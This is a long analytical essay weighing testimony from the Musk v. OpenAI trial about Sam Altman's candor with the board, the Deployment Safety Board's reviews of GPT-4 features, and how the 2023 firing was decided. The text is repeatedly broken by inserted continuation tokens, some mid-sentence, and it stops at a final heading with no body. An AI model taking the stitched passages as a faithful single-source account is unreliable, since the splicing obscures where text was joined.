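On 25 February 2023 Zilis texted a friend, "Have to resign OpenAI board btw," explaining that "E's effort has become well-known." "E" was Musk, who was preparing the AI company that became xAI. She wrote that there was "nothing to be done" when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and is going to recruit from OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers showed the jury the exchange as exhibit DX 1017. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reported that Zilis also told her friend she was "bummed" because the board had been "a nice way to maintain contribution while raising kids".

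At the time, The Information's *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board* gave a vaguer reason, noting only that her departure followed Musk's public criticism of OpenAI.

OpenAI alleged that she had known about Musk's plans while serving on its board, before they were public. Her deposition suggests otherwise. She said that Altman called to tell her he had heard about a competing venture, and that she replied, "Well if that's true, this is the time to resign." But "has become well-known," the phrase she used in her message to a friend, sounds as if she already knew about the plans before word got out. She also told the friend that Musk had "proactively apologized" for costing her friends, so he had discussed the matter with her by then. Lopatto concluded that Zilis must have known about xAI, given how much time she and Musk spent together. That's likely, but the texts don't show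 how long she had known.

If it was months, she sat on OpenAI's board while its former co-founder prepared to recruit its staff, and she kept quiet about it. That would be a more serious failure of candor than anything she described in Altman's handling of Helion.

### A kind text and a lawsuit

Eddy also used the text Zilis sent Altman on 17 November 2023, the day the board fired him (exhibit DX 1290). Zilis wrote that she hoped he was OK, that she had "no idea what's going on" and that she cared about him "as a person first and foremost".

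The press accounts don't report her explaining the text, though she told the jury that she had considered Altman a friend. It would be a mistake to read much into it, because people send kind messages to friends who have just lost their jobs, even friends whose work they have criticized, and don't usually bring up the criticism. The text is most useful for the phrase "no idea what's going on", which confirms that she had no inside knowledge of why the board had acted.

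A year later, Zilis sued Altman. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in November, named her as a plaintiff alongside Musk and xAI, with the same lawyers. She sued "derivatively", meaning on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit, so any money she won would have gone to the nonprofit. The complaint accused Altman of "rampant self-dealing". Zilis and Musk also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which lets a private person bring a case that normally belongs to the state. The attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

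By May 2025 Zilis was no longer a plaintiff. Gold reported that she left the case at her own request, but the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) suggests she left less voluntarily. A footnote says the plaintiffs had removed claims the court had dismissed, along with the parties attached to those claims. It does not name Zilis, and both accounts could be partly true. She had put her name to an accusation of self-dealing against Altman long before she told a jury about Helion, and Musk's lawyers still represented her when she testified.

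### How much to believe

Zilis conceded under cross-examination that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or not to create a for-profit subsidiary. Such promises were central to Musk's case, so he can't have wanted to hear that. Lopatto's conclusion that "you might as well assume she's saying what Musk wants to hear" therefore goes too far. Zilis's admission deserves more weight than the rest of her testimony because it goes against her bias toward Musk.

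Bias matters because it makes a witness more likely to say something whether or not it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral former director would complain about Altman's candor 80 percent of the time if he had misled the board and 10 percent of the time if he hadn't. The complaint would multiply the odds that he misled the board by eight. Now suppose that a director close to Musk would complain 90 percent of the time in the first case and 45 percent in the second. Her complaint would only double the odds, but it would still be evidence against Altman unless she was equally likely to complain in both cases.

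Readers should also discount some of Zilis's statements more than others. The discount should be largest when a statement helps Musk and nobody else can confirm it. It matters little when other witnesses or documents independently establish the same fact.

| What Zilis said | Support from others or from documents | What is missing or counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The outside directors had no warning of ChatGPT's release | Toner and McCauley agree | No testimony from the other three outside directors |
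| The "entire board" voiced extreme concern about it | None reported | No date or minutes for the meeting |
| Altman and Brockman had stakes in Helion | Brockman's testimony and reporting on Altman's stake | Nothing; the board knew |
| The Helion discussions lacked candor | None reported | No example of a fact withheld |
| She objected to the Helion deal | None reported | Board minutes could settle it |
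| As a director she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk | None reported | Her text to him about the Microsoft deal |
| She changed her mind about Microsoft | Her votes and text show her earlier view | Only her word on when and why it changed |
| She resigned because of Musk's rival company | Her texts of February 2023 | She forgot Altman's call; unclear when she learned of Musk's plans |

Zilis's complaint about ChatGPT is well supported because Toner and McCauley made it too, and their evidence does not depend on her reliability. The basic facts of the Helion deal are not in dispute, but they show Altman and Brockman handling a conflict of interest more or less as they should. Her claim that the discussions about Helion lacked candor is the damaging part of her account, and it has the least support.

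## The recorded depositions of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley

Toner and McCauley were two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, so they could explain the decision in a way that Zilis could not. Toner testified that no single act had caused the firing and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner also spoke of "manipulation" of the board's processes.

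McCauley was more specific, agreeing that all six incidents on a list a lawyer read to her, including the release of ChatGPT, had contributed to the firing. But she didn't accept all of the lawyer's wording. Asked about Altman's "foot-dragging" over a safety expert for the board, she replied more mildly that the failure of "that process" had "exacerbated our concerns". The court unsealed her answers in January 2026, and Heath published them. Toner's deposition adds three matters that are not on the lawyer's list: an attempt to remove Adam D'Angelo from the board, Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and a donation he wanted to make to Will Hurd.

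Wherever the directors accuse Altman of saying something false, the false version was the convenient one for him. That pattern can be better evidence than any single incident, because the honest mistakes every chief executive makes in front of a board should go in both directions. Altman should sometimes have told people that a model still needed a safety review when it didn't. But people who already distrust someone tend to collect the examples that fit, and nobody would have complained to the directors that Altman had been too cautious about a safety review, or remembered it two years later. The number of incidents therefore matters less than whether the best-documented ones withstand scrutiny.

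The complaints also differ in kind, and the jury heard about only some of them, as far as reporters recorded.

| Incident | Among McCauley's six? | Kind of complaint | Did the jury hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Yes | False statement to the directors | No report of it; in the unsealed transcripts |
| GPT-4 test in India | Yes | Omission | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers | Yes | False statement to Mira Murati | Yes |
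| Release of ChatGPT | Yes | Omission | Yes |
| Safety expert for the board | Yes | Dispute over a board seat | No report of it; in the unsealed transcripts |
| Words attributed to McCauley | Yes | False statement to Ilya Sutskever, in a dispute over a board seat | Yes |
| Attempt to remove D'Angelo | No | Dispute over a board seat | No report of it; in the unsealed transcripts |
| Ownership of the Startup Fund | No | Omission | Yes |
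| Proposed donation to Hurd | No | Poor judgment; Altman told the directors | No report of it; in the unsealed transcripts |

### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

Three of McCauley's six incidents concern the Deployment Safety Board, the review committee that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. The incidents give a rough picture of how it operated. One dispute is about three enhancements to GPT-4, so the committee could approve or hold back individual features as well as whole models. Microsoft was also supposed to wait for the committee's approval. OpenAI's lawyers apparently had a say in whether a new model needed a review at all.

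The reviewers had no standard test to apply. Toner said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", Robertson and colleagues reported. She meant that developers put things together and see what happens, so there is no clear-cut way to find out whether the result is safe. That helps explain her remark that the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She was crediting the reviewers with making improvised checks more orderly, though this was limited praise for a committee reviewing some of the most advanced AI models in the world.

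She still worried about the committee's "fragility" when she gave her deposition, according to Local News Matters. She had been off the board for more than a year by then, but she had seen why such a committee might be fragile. It could review only what people brought to it, and it depended on the two companies to respect its decisions.

The nonprofit's directors relied on the committee to examine the models and on Altman to tell them what it had decided. If he misreported its decisions, the directors would believe that a safeguard was working when it wasn't.

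### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. "Winter 2022" probably means the end of that year, because OpenAI had shown the directors GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023.

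In the published exchange, McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the safety board counted against him, but she did not say in what way it was untrue. The lawyer asked about Altman's "representation" that the safety board had approved all three enhancements, and she answered, "Yes, that was a factor." The lawyer used the word "misrepresentation" in two of the other questions, but not in this one. The explanation of how the statement was untrue comes from Hagey's reporting. Her sources probably included the directors, so her account should not count as independent corroboration.

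The committee's records would show whether it approved the other two enhancements, and therefore who is right, but none of the published excerpts includes them.

Reports of the trial include no specific answer from Altman about this incident. He might have misunderstood the committee's decision, repeated what an employee told him, or expected approvals that never came. Any of these would make the statement careless rather than dishonest. But the directors had no other routine way of knowing what the committee had approved, and he was apparently wrong about two of the three enhancements. Even if he believed what he said, Toner had good reason to stop taking his word for it.

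### The test in India

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The jury heard about this from Toner's recording and from the in-person testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for AGI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that Campbell said the model did not present a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful.

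McCauley found out by chance when an employee stopped her on the way out of a board meeting and asked whether she had heard about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the directors. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, an AI newsletter post by thezvi, quotes their account. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, summarized by Windows Central, describes the same encounter without naming McCauley. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

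Altman is accused only of keeping quiet about the model's release, which he did not carry out himself. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi, who believes Altman deserved to be fired, goes further and says that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. Neither director says in the published testimony that he gave permission, and the lawyer who questioned McCauley asked only about his "failure to disclose" the test.

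That accusation assumes that Altman knew about the test when he briefed the board, and nobody has produced a document showing that he did. He probably knew, because an ordinary employee had heard of the breach and thought it serious enough to raise with a director in a corridor, and Altman was in much closer contact with Microsoft than most employees were. Still, Microsoft was not open about the test. In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote that Microsoft at first denied the testing and changed its position only after a former OpenAI employee's whistleblowing report and questions from the press.

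If Altman did know, failing to tell the board was worse than his silence about ChatGPT. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had bypassed a safety committee that the two companies ran jointly, and the directors' main job was to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. They could not ask Microsoft for an explanation or ask for tighter rules unless somebody told them what had happened.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

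OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an update to GPT-4, in November 2023, the month the board fired Altman. The lawyer asked McCauley about Altman's "misrepresentation" that OpenAI's legal department had told him the model did not need a safety review. She agreed that this had counted against him and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman had made the claim to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and the screenshots came from her Slack account.

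Murati confirmed the story under oath in a deposition that the court played on 6 May. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who was OpenAI's general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. What Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* says The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, and the details match the question McCauley was asked.

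This is the best-supported of the false statements attributed to Altman. There was a written record, and Murati, to whom he made the statement, has contradicted it under oath. She had also checked it with the head of the department he was citing. Murati had less reason than Toner or McCauley to justify the firing, because she had publicly supported Altman's return and criticized how the board had acted.

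A misunderstanding is still possible. Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she did not claim to have heard any conversation between them. Kwon might have said that the law didn't require a review, and Altman might have taken this to mean that OpenAI could skip it. Murati described the difference between the two accounts as "misalignment", which leaves room for an honest mistake, though her "No" leaves less. Kwon's account of what he told Altman would help a great deal, but the reports of Murati's testimony don't include one.

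Reports conflict about whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed before its release. Local News Matters, covering Toner's recording, reported that OpenAI released the model without a review and that Altman told the board it did not need one. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked his expert witness to assume much the same thing, according to Piedmont Exedra. But Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. Her version is more likely to be right because she was describing something she did herself. Toner may have been talking about what the directors believed in November 2023, before they knew what Murati had done.

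If Murati is right, Altman's statement did not lead OpenAI to release an unreviewed model to the public. This is reassuring about safety at OpenAI but does little to defend Altman, since the review took place only because Murati, his chief technology officer, checked his claim with someone else.

It also matters whom Altman told, because the board said when it announced his firing that he had not been candid "in his communications with the board". A false statement to Murati is not strictly a communication with the board, and only Local News Matters reports that he also made the claim to the directors. The directors could still reasonably care about a false statement to Murati, because much of what they knew about OpenAI came from executives such as her, and she could not inform them properly if Altman was misleading her.

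### A safety expert for the board

By the middle of 2023 the board had six members, three executives and three independent directors. They had been trying for months to add more. The candidates included four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background" instead. When a lawyer asked whether he had been dragging his feet, she said, "I think that's a fair description." She added that he had "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked".

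This was an ordinary disagreement. Altman was a director with one vote, like the others, and was entitled to want colleagues who knew how to run a fast-growing technology company, just as the independent directors were entitled to want someone who could judge independently whether a model was safe. The board was split evenly between executives and outsiders, so a seventh member might have decided every close vote, which gave both sides reason to be stubborn. The only complaint about candor here is that Altman may have delayed the appointment instead of opposing it openly.

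McCauley also doubted that Bret Taylor, who became the board's chairman when Altman returned, could make decisions about Altman impartially. Taylor was one of the people Altman had recommended. McCauley recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor months before the firing, and that Taylor had said he had known Altman for a very long time. She had heard this from D'Angelo and was openly unsure of the details. If her account is accurate, it reflects well on Taylor that he volunteered this.

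thezvi makes a good point against the idea that Altman was methodically taking over the board. In early 2023 it still had nine members, and by that newsletter's count at least five of them were loyal to Altman. He could have used that majority to elect more allies. Instead three friendly directors left within a few months and nobody replaced them. An executive who was determined to control the board would hardly have let this happen, although he may have become more determined once he no longer had a majority.

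### The words attributed to McCauley

In October 2023, Toner and several co-authors published a paper on AI safety. It discussed criticism OpenAI had received because users could "jailbreak" its products, or get around their safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her about it. She testified that he was "concerned about the content of the paper" at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI.

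Altman's concern was understandable, because a paper bearing a director's name repeated criticism of the company she helped oversee, and investigators might well read it. He could have asked the board to discuss whether she should stay.

According to McCauley, Altman misrepresented her views to another director, Sutskever, allegedly telling him she had said Toner should "obviously" leave the board. Field and Lopatto reported that the jury heard about this dispute and that McCauley denied saying this. She confirmed in her deposition that the misrepresentation was among the reasons for Altman's firing.

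Removing a director from the six-member board took four votes. If Altman and Brockman were in favor of removing Toner, they needed two more. By telling Sutskever that McCauley already agreed, Altman would have made Sutskever's vote look like the deciding one. thezvi considers this lie alone enough to require Altman's dismissal, and notes that Hagey called it the most egregious.

McCauley knows firsthand what she said about Toner, but Altman allegedly made the statement to Sutskever, so the evidence that he made it depends on Sutskever. Altman may also have spoken to McCauley about the paper, heard some sympathy for his position and exaggerated it, as people often do when trying to win an argument. But a director who heard "obviously" would take it as a report of McCauley's firm view. If Altman made the statement and McCauley had expressed no such view, he made a false statement to Sutskever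 about McCauley in order to remove Toner.

As far as the press reported, Altman did not specifically answer this accusation at the trial. He told the jury that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board but had not meant to deceive it, according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026).

### The attempt to remove D'Angelo

Toner also described an earlier attempt to change the board, which began in April 2023. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which gives users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down.

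This surprised Toner because the directors had recently discussed which conflicts were acceptable. They had decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's, and Quora wasn't training any. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was making communication inside OpenAI difficult. Toner then called Altman and persuaded him to discuss the problem with D'Angelo before trying to remove him.

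She later heard that this conversation had not really taken place. Either Altman never had it, she said, or he told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "sort of searching for an excuse", because D'Angelo had become more active in overseeing OpenAI.

Her suspicion seems more reasonable given how Altman treated other directors. In July 2022 or soon after, he voted to keep Zilis despite her ties to Musk. In October 2022, in messages that Heath also published, Sutskever complained that he felt "betrayed" because Reid Hoffman had founded "a direct competitor", the AI company Inflection. Altman had some criticism of Hoffman too, but wrote that he was "generally a good board member". Zilis and Hoffman both had more serious conflicts than D'Angelo, whose company was only buying access to others' models.

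Altman has a possible defense. Hoffman and Zilis had both left by April 2023, and the directors might reasonably have become stricter after ChatGPT's success. Poe was also competing with ChatGPT for users by then. But Altman didn't give these reasons, according to Toner, and a director who thinks an agreed rule is too lenient should say so.

Toner's evidence about the emails is firsthand, and the messages could confirm it. She wasn't present for the conversation between Altman and D'Angelo, and she was unsure whether they had spoken about the matter at all. The worst reading is that Altman broke a promise to her, though D'Angelo kept his seat.

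### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI supported it with its name and its engineers' time and expertise. D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund was structured and whether it might create conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He didn't know, so he emailed the other directors and possibly some executives. In the discussion that followed, Toner testified, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

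At first they worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors, who might not benefit from the help OpenAI was giving the fund's companies. Then they became concerned that Altman had not told them he owned the fund. Toner said Altman sat on the board as a "supposedly independent" director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI's own definition was narrower and covered only people from outside the company. Altman's lack of a stake still mattered, because it let him vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

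Altman said that he owned the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, according to thezvi's report of Hagey's account. That could well be true, and it would make the arrangement much less troubling. Someone can own a fund on paper without being due any of its profits, and a stake in a fund that invests in other companies is not a stake in OpenAI. Toner's phrase "a financial stake in the fund" may therefore give the wrong impression. The published excerpts don't show what Altman stood to earn.

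Altman's answer explains why he owned the fund but not why he hadn't told the directors. If the arrangement was temporary and harmless, he could have explained it in a few sentences. Instead, they learned of it because strangers at a dinner asked D'Angelo a question he couldn't answer.

Field and Lopatto wrote that the firing was "primarily" about the fund. This is hard to reconcile with Toner's statement that it was not about any one action, and the lawyer who took McCauley through six reasons did not mention the fund. The reporters were summarizing the recording as it played, and the lawyers may have spent longer on the fund. It's better to treat the fund as one of several reasons. The omission is fairly clear, since Altman's reported answer accepts that he owned the fund, but it's much less clear that the omission did any harm.

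### The donation to Will Hurd

Altman also wanted to give what Toner believed was several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's election campaign. Heath describes Hurd as a congressman who was in talks to join the board. In fact Hurd left Congress in January 2021 and became a director later that year. Toner said that Altman expected him "to come back onto the board", so she must have been talking about 2023, when Hurd had resigned to run for president. (Federal law limits what one person may give directly to a candidate to a few thousand dollars, so the money would presumably have gone to an outside group that supported him.)

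Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner still saw it as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". A director who owed his main political funding to the chief executive would have found it hard to vote against him.

As evidence about candor, though, the episode helps Altman. He told the directors what he was considering and did not go ahead after they objected, which is how a board is supposed to work. Toner suspected that he might already have discussed the money with Hurd, but she raised this only as a possibility.

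### "A culture of lying"

In her most quoted testimony, McCauley said that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's "pattern of lying" and that "there was a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". Atkins (2026) used a version of the phrase in its headline, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. Five days later, Molo repeated the accusation to Altman in cross-examination.

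McCauley was an outside director who did not work at OpenAI, so she had little chance to see this culture for herself. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the board "was hearing about" it, so her evidence depends on the people who told her. In the reported testimony, she described no occasion on which an employee lied because Altman did, and all the false statements the lawyer asked her about were Altman's own. Even someone inside the company would struggle to know that employees were copying him, since people also lie at work for reasons unrelated to the chief executive.

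The same caution applies to her account of the days after the firing. She said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup," but she was not on those calls.

McCauley's testimony was stronger on the directors' own state of mind. She said they had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives. She also described "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on his behavior. She had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investor pressure, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She can testify to those doubts directly, and they explain her vote even if some of what she had heard was wrong.

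SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied fostering a toxic culture of lying and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. McCauley's testimony can't settle the matter, because the executives who had complained to the board were the people best placed to confirm or contradict her.

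## The executives' evidence and how the board reached its decision

The independent directors learned much of what they knew about Altman's conduct inside OpenAI from two senior executives, Murati and Sutskever, who was also a director. Toner testified that the firing started with Sutskever coming to her with his concerns, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

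In their 2024 article in The Economist, Toner and McCauley attributed the phrase "a toxic culture of lying" to unnamed senior leaders. Toner also said that executives had accused Altman of "psychological abuse", and that some of them had since tried to "minimise what they told us". Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* suggests that she meant Murati. Sutskever and Murati later testified under oath, so it's possible to compare their own accounts with what the directors said they had heard.

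### The 52-page memo

Sutskever testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had already told D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley what he thought of Altman when one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever collected them in a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman.

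Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Altman and Brockman were the only directors he left out. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

A board that is thinking of dismissing its chief executive has to talk without him at some point, and Brockman, the chairman, could hardly have judged a memo about himself. So the directors had reason to leave both men out, even though they had complained that information was withheld from the board. It's easier to criticize the directors for never asking either man for his side afterwards.

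Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the jury he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His deposition makes this sound less deliberate. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him didn't seem feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with him. Then several directors left in quick succession. If that's right, the board fired Altman in November 2023 partly because those directors had left, and not only because of anything he had done that autumn.

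### How much came from Murati

Sutskever said that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer Eddy went through the memo with him and asked how he knew what he had written.

| Allegation in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo | Screenshots from Murati | Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose view it was |
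| The startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, passing on what Brad Lightcap, another executive, had told her | Lightcap or people at Y Combinator |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Material from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had been in meetings with both of them |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, a former colleague, against each other | Murati | Amodei |
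| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own dealings with Altman | Pachocki |

Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about any of this. When Eddy asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested that the directors talk to several people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had.

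The Y Combinator allegation is the weakest of these because it had passed through Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever before it reached the directors. Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He had heard this from Murati and never asked Brockman about it, although Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip".

Field reported that Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Where Sutskever was repeating Murati, though, the directors were hearing one person's account twice, which would normally be much less convincing than separate accounts from two senior executives. Screenshots are more reliable than gossip because they show what someone wrote, no matter who passes them on. But Murati chose which ones to pass on, and a few messages without the rest of the conversation can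 mislead.

One of the memo's complaints sounds more like indecision than dishonesty. It was that Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected them. Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, and the episode was almost three years old when the board fired Altman.

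The allegation about Pachocki is stronger, because Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived the conflicting statements as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected before he could answer, and Eddy moved on.

Eddy also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever said he had once thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". Eddy asked whether he had learned any facts since then that changed his view, and he said no. He was admitting that he should have checked, which is a serious admission about a memo that helped get Altman fired, but he didn't say that checking would have cleared Altman.

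### Murati on Altman as a manager

Murati's criticism of Altman began well before the firing. She listed her complaints about his management in a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and apparently gave it to him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and that executives kept having to change priorities and move staff around. She objected to hearing about his concerns from others. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman thought "it didn't matter how we got to this number".

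She proposed modest remedies. If Altman was unsure how a project was going, he should "go directly to Mira" and ask for reviews until he understood it. In the passages Field quotes, she does not accuse him of lying or suggest that he should leave.

In recorded testimony that the jury saw on 6 May, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive with her and others, Khaleej Times reported. She also said he had pitted executives against each other and undermined her as technology chief. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, the problems continued after his return, when he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

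Murati called her concerns "completely management related", while the directors said theirs were about candor and oversight. This is partly because they held different positions. A chief executive who tells each colleague something different is a bad manager to those colleagues and an unreliable source to a board that relies on the chief executive for information. But the difference also means that Murati didn't endorse every conclusion the directors drew from her complaints. Apart from her account of GPT-4 Turbo, where she contradicted Altman on a specific fact, most of her reported evidence is about his leadership style.

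Murati wrote the 2022 document while she was one of Altman's senior executives and expected to keep working for him. She now runs her own AI startup and may gain from criticizing OpenAI's chief executive, but that can't explain what she wrote then.

### The interim chief executive

Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This is consistent with her complaints, since someone can think their boss is chaotic and sometimes deceptive and still be alarmed if the board fires him suddenly, without a plan for what follows.

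Murati had helped the directors, and they had named her interim chief executive, so Toner expected her to support the decision. Instead, Toner testified, Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" that weekend. Toner said Murati was waiting "to see which way the wind would blow" and didn't realize "that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati was also "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the decision.

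The text messages mostly support Toner's account. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that things were "directionally very bad", that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", and that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", referring to Microsoft's Nadella. When the board issued a statement that Sunday standing by its decision, she told Nadella she was "not putting my name on this", or words very close to that. By then she had also tried to rehire Altman, which largely explains why the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear.

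Murati's text about "all the reasons" also weakens the complaint that the board wouldn't explain itself, at least to her. She may have found the reasons inadequate, but she had supplied some of them, and other employees, who knew far less, were following her lead. Toner has her own interest in blaming Murati for the collapse of the board's plan. The board could also have asked Murati whether she would defend the decision before making a plan that depended on her.

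### How the directors decided

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed the document that dismissed Altman, and they told him the next day. According to Field and Lopatto, Toner said in her deposition that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to tell his side of the story, that the board had not pulled their personnel files, and that it had no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

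Some of these omissions are worse than others. Microsoft had no vote, and the directors had a good reason not to ask an investor for permission, since their job was to put the mission ahead of investors. But giving Microsoft so little time to prepare was unwise, because it could offer the whole staff jobs. The personnel files might have contained complaints like Murati's, or nothing of interest.

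Failing to hear Altman was worse, because several of the allegations depend on what he believed when he spoke. Only he could have explained, for instance, why he thought the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and the directors could then have checked his explanation against the committee's records. They could also have quickly asked Kwon what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo.

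The directors acted quietly because they feared Altman would stop them. Toner said on the podcast in 2024 that if he had "any inkling" of their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to keep them from getting as far as firing him, The Verge reported. Sutskever gave much the same reason for keeping the memo from him. Their fear was reasonable, given that Altman was back in charge within five days. But his quick return is also evidence against secrecy, because employees who had heard no explanation were much easier to turn against the board.

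A better argument for not hearing Altman is that if the directors no longer believed what he told them, another conversation would not have helped much, because they would have had to discount his answers too. After she resigned, Toner wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and not about slowing down its work, Fortune (2023) reported.

But that argument doesn't cover Kwon or the committee's records. And the need for secrecy ended once four directors had signed. At that point they could have suspended Altman, told the staff they were investigating specific statements, and asked him and the other executives about them. This might have failed too, since Altman would still have had Microsoft and most of the staff on his side, but employees would have had much less to object to. Instead, the outside investigation came only after Altman had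 returned.

Sutskever also criticized the process. He said in his deposition that it was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced", and told the jury that his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He shares the blame, since he supplied the unchecked memo and cast the vote that made a majority. Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor behind it.

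The board's bad process makes its vote weaker evidence for the allegations, because the directors voted without a hearing, which could have caught mistakes. It does not show that the allegations were false, so the evidence the directors relied on has to be judged separately. Murati has since sworn that what Altman told her about the legal department was untrue, so that allegation no longer depends on whether the directors checked it in 2023. The story about Y Combinator was weak when Sutskever wrote it down and is no stronger now.

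### The call with Anthropic

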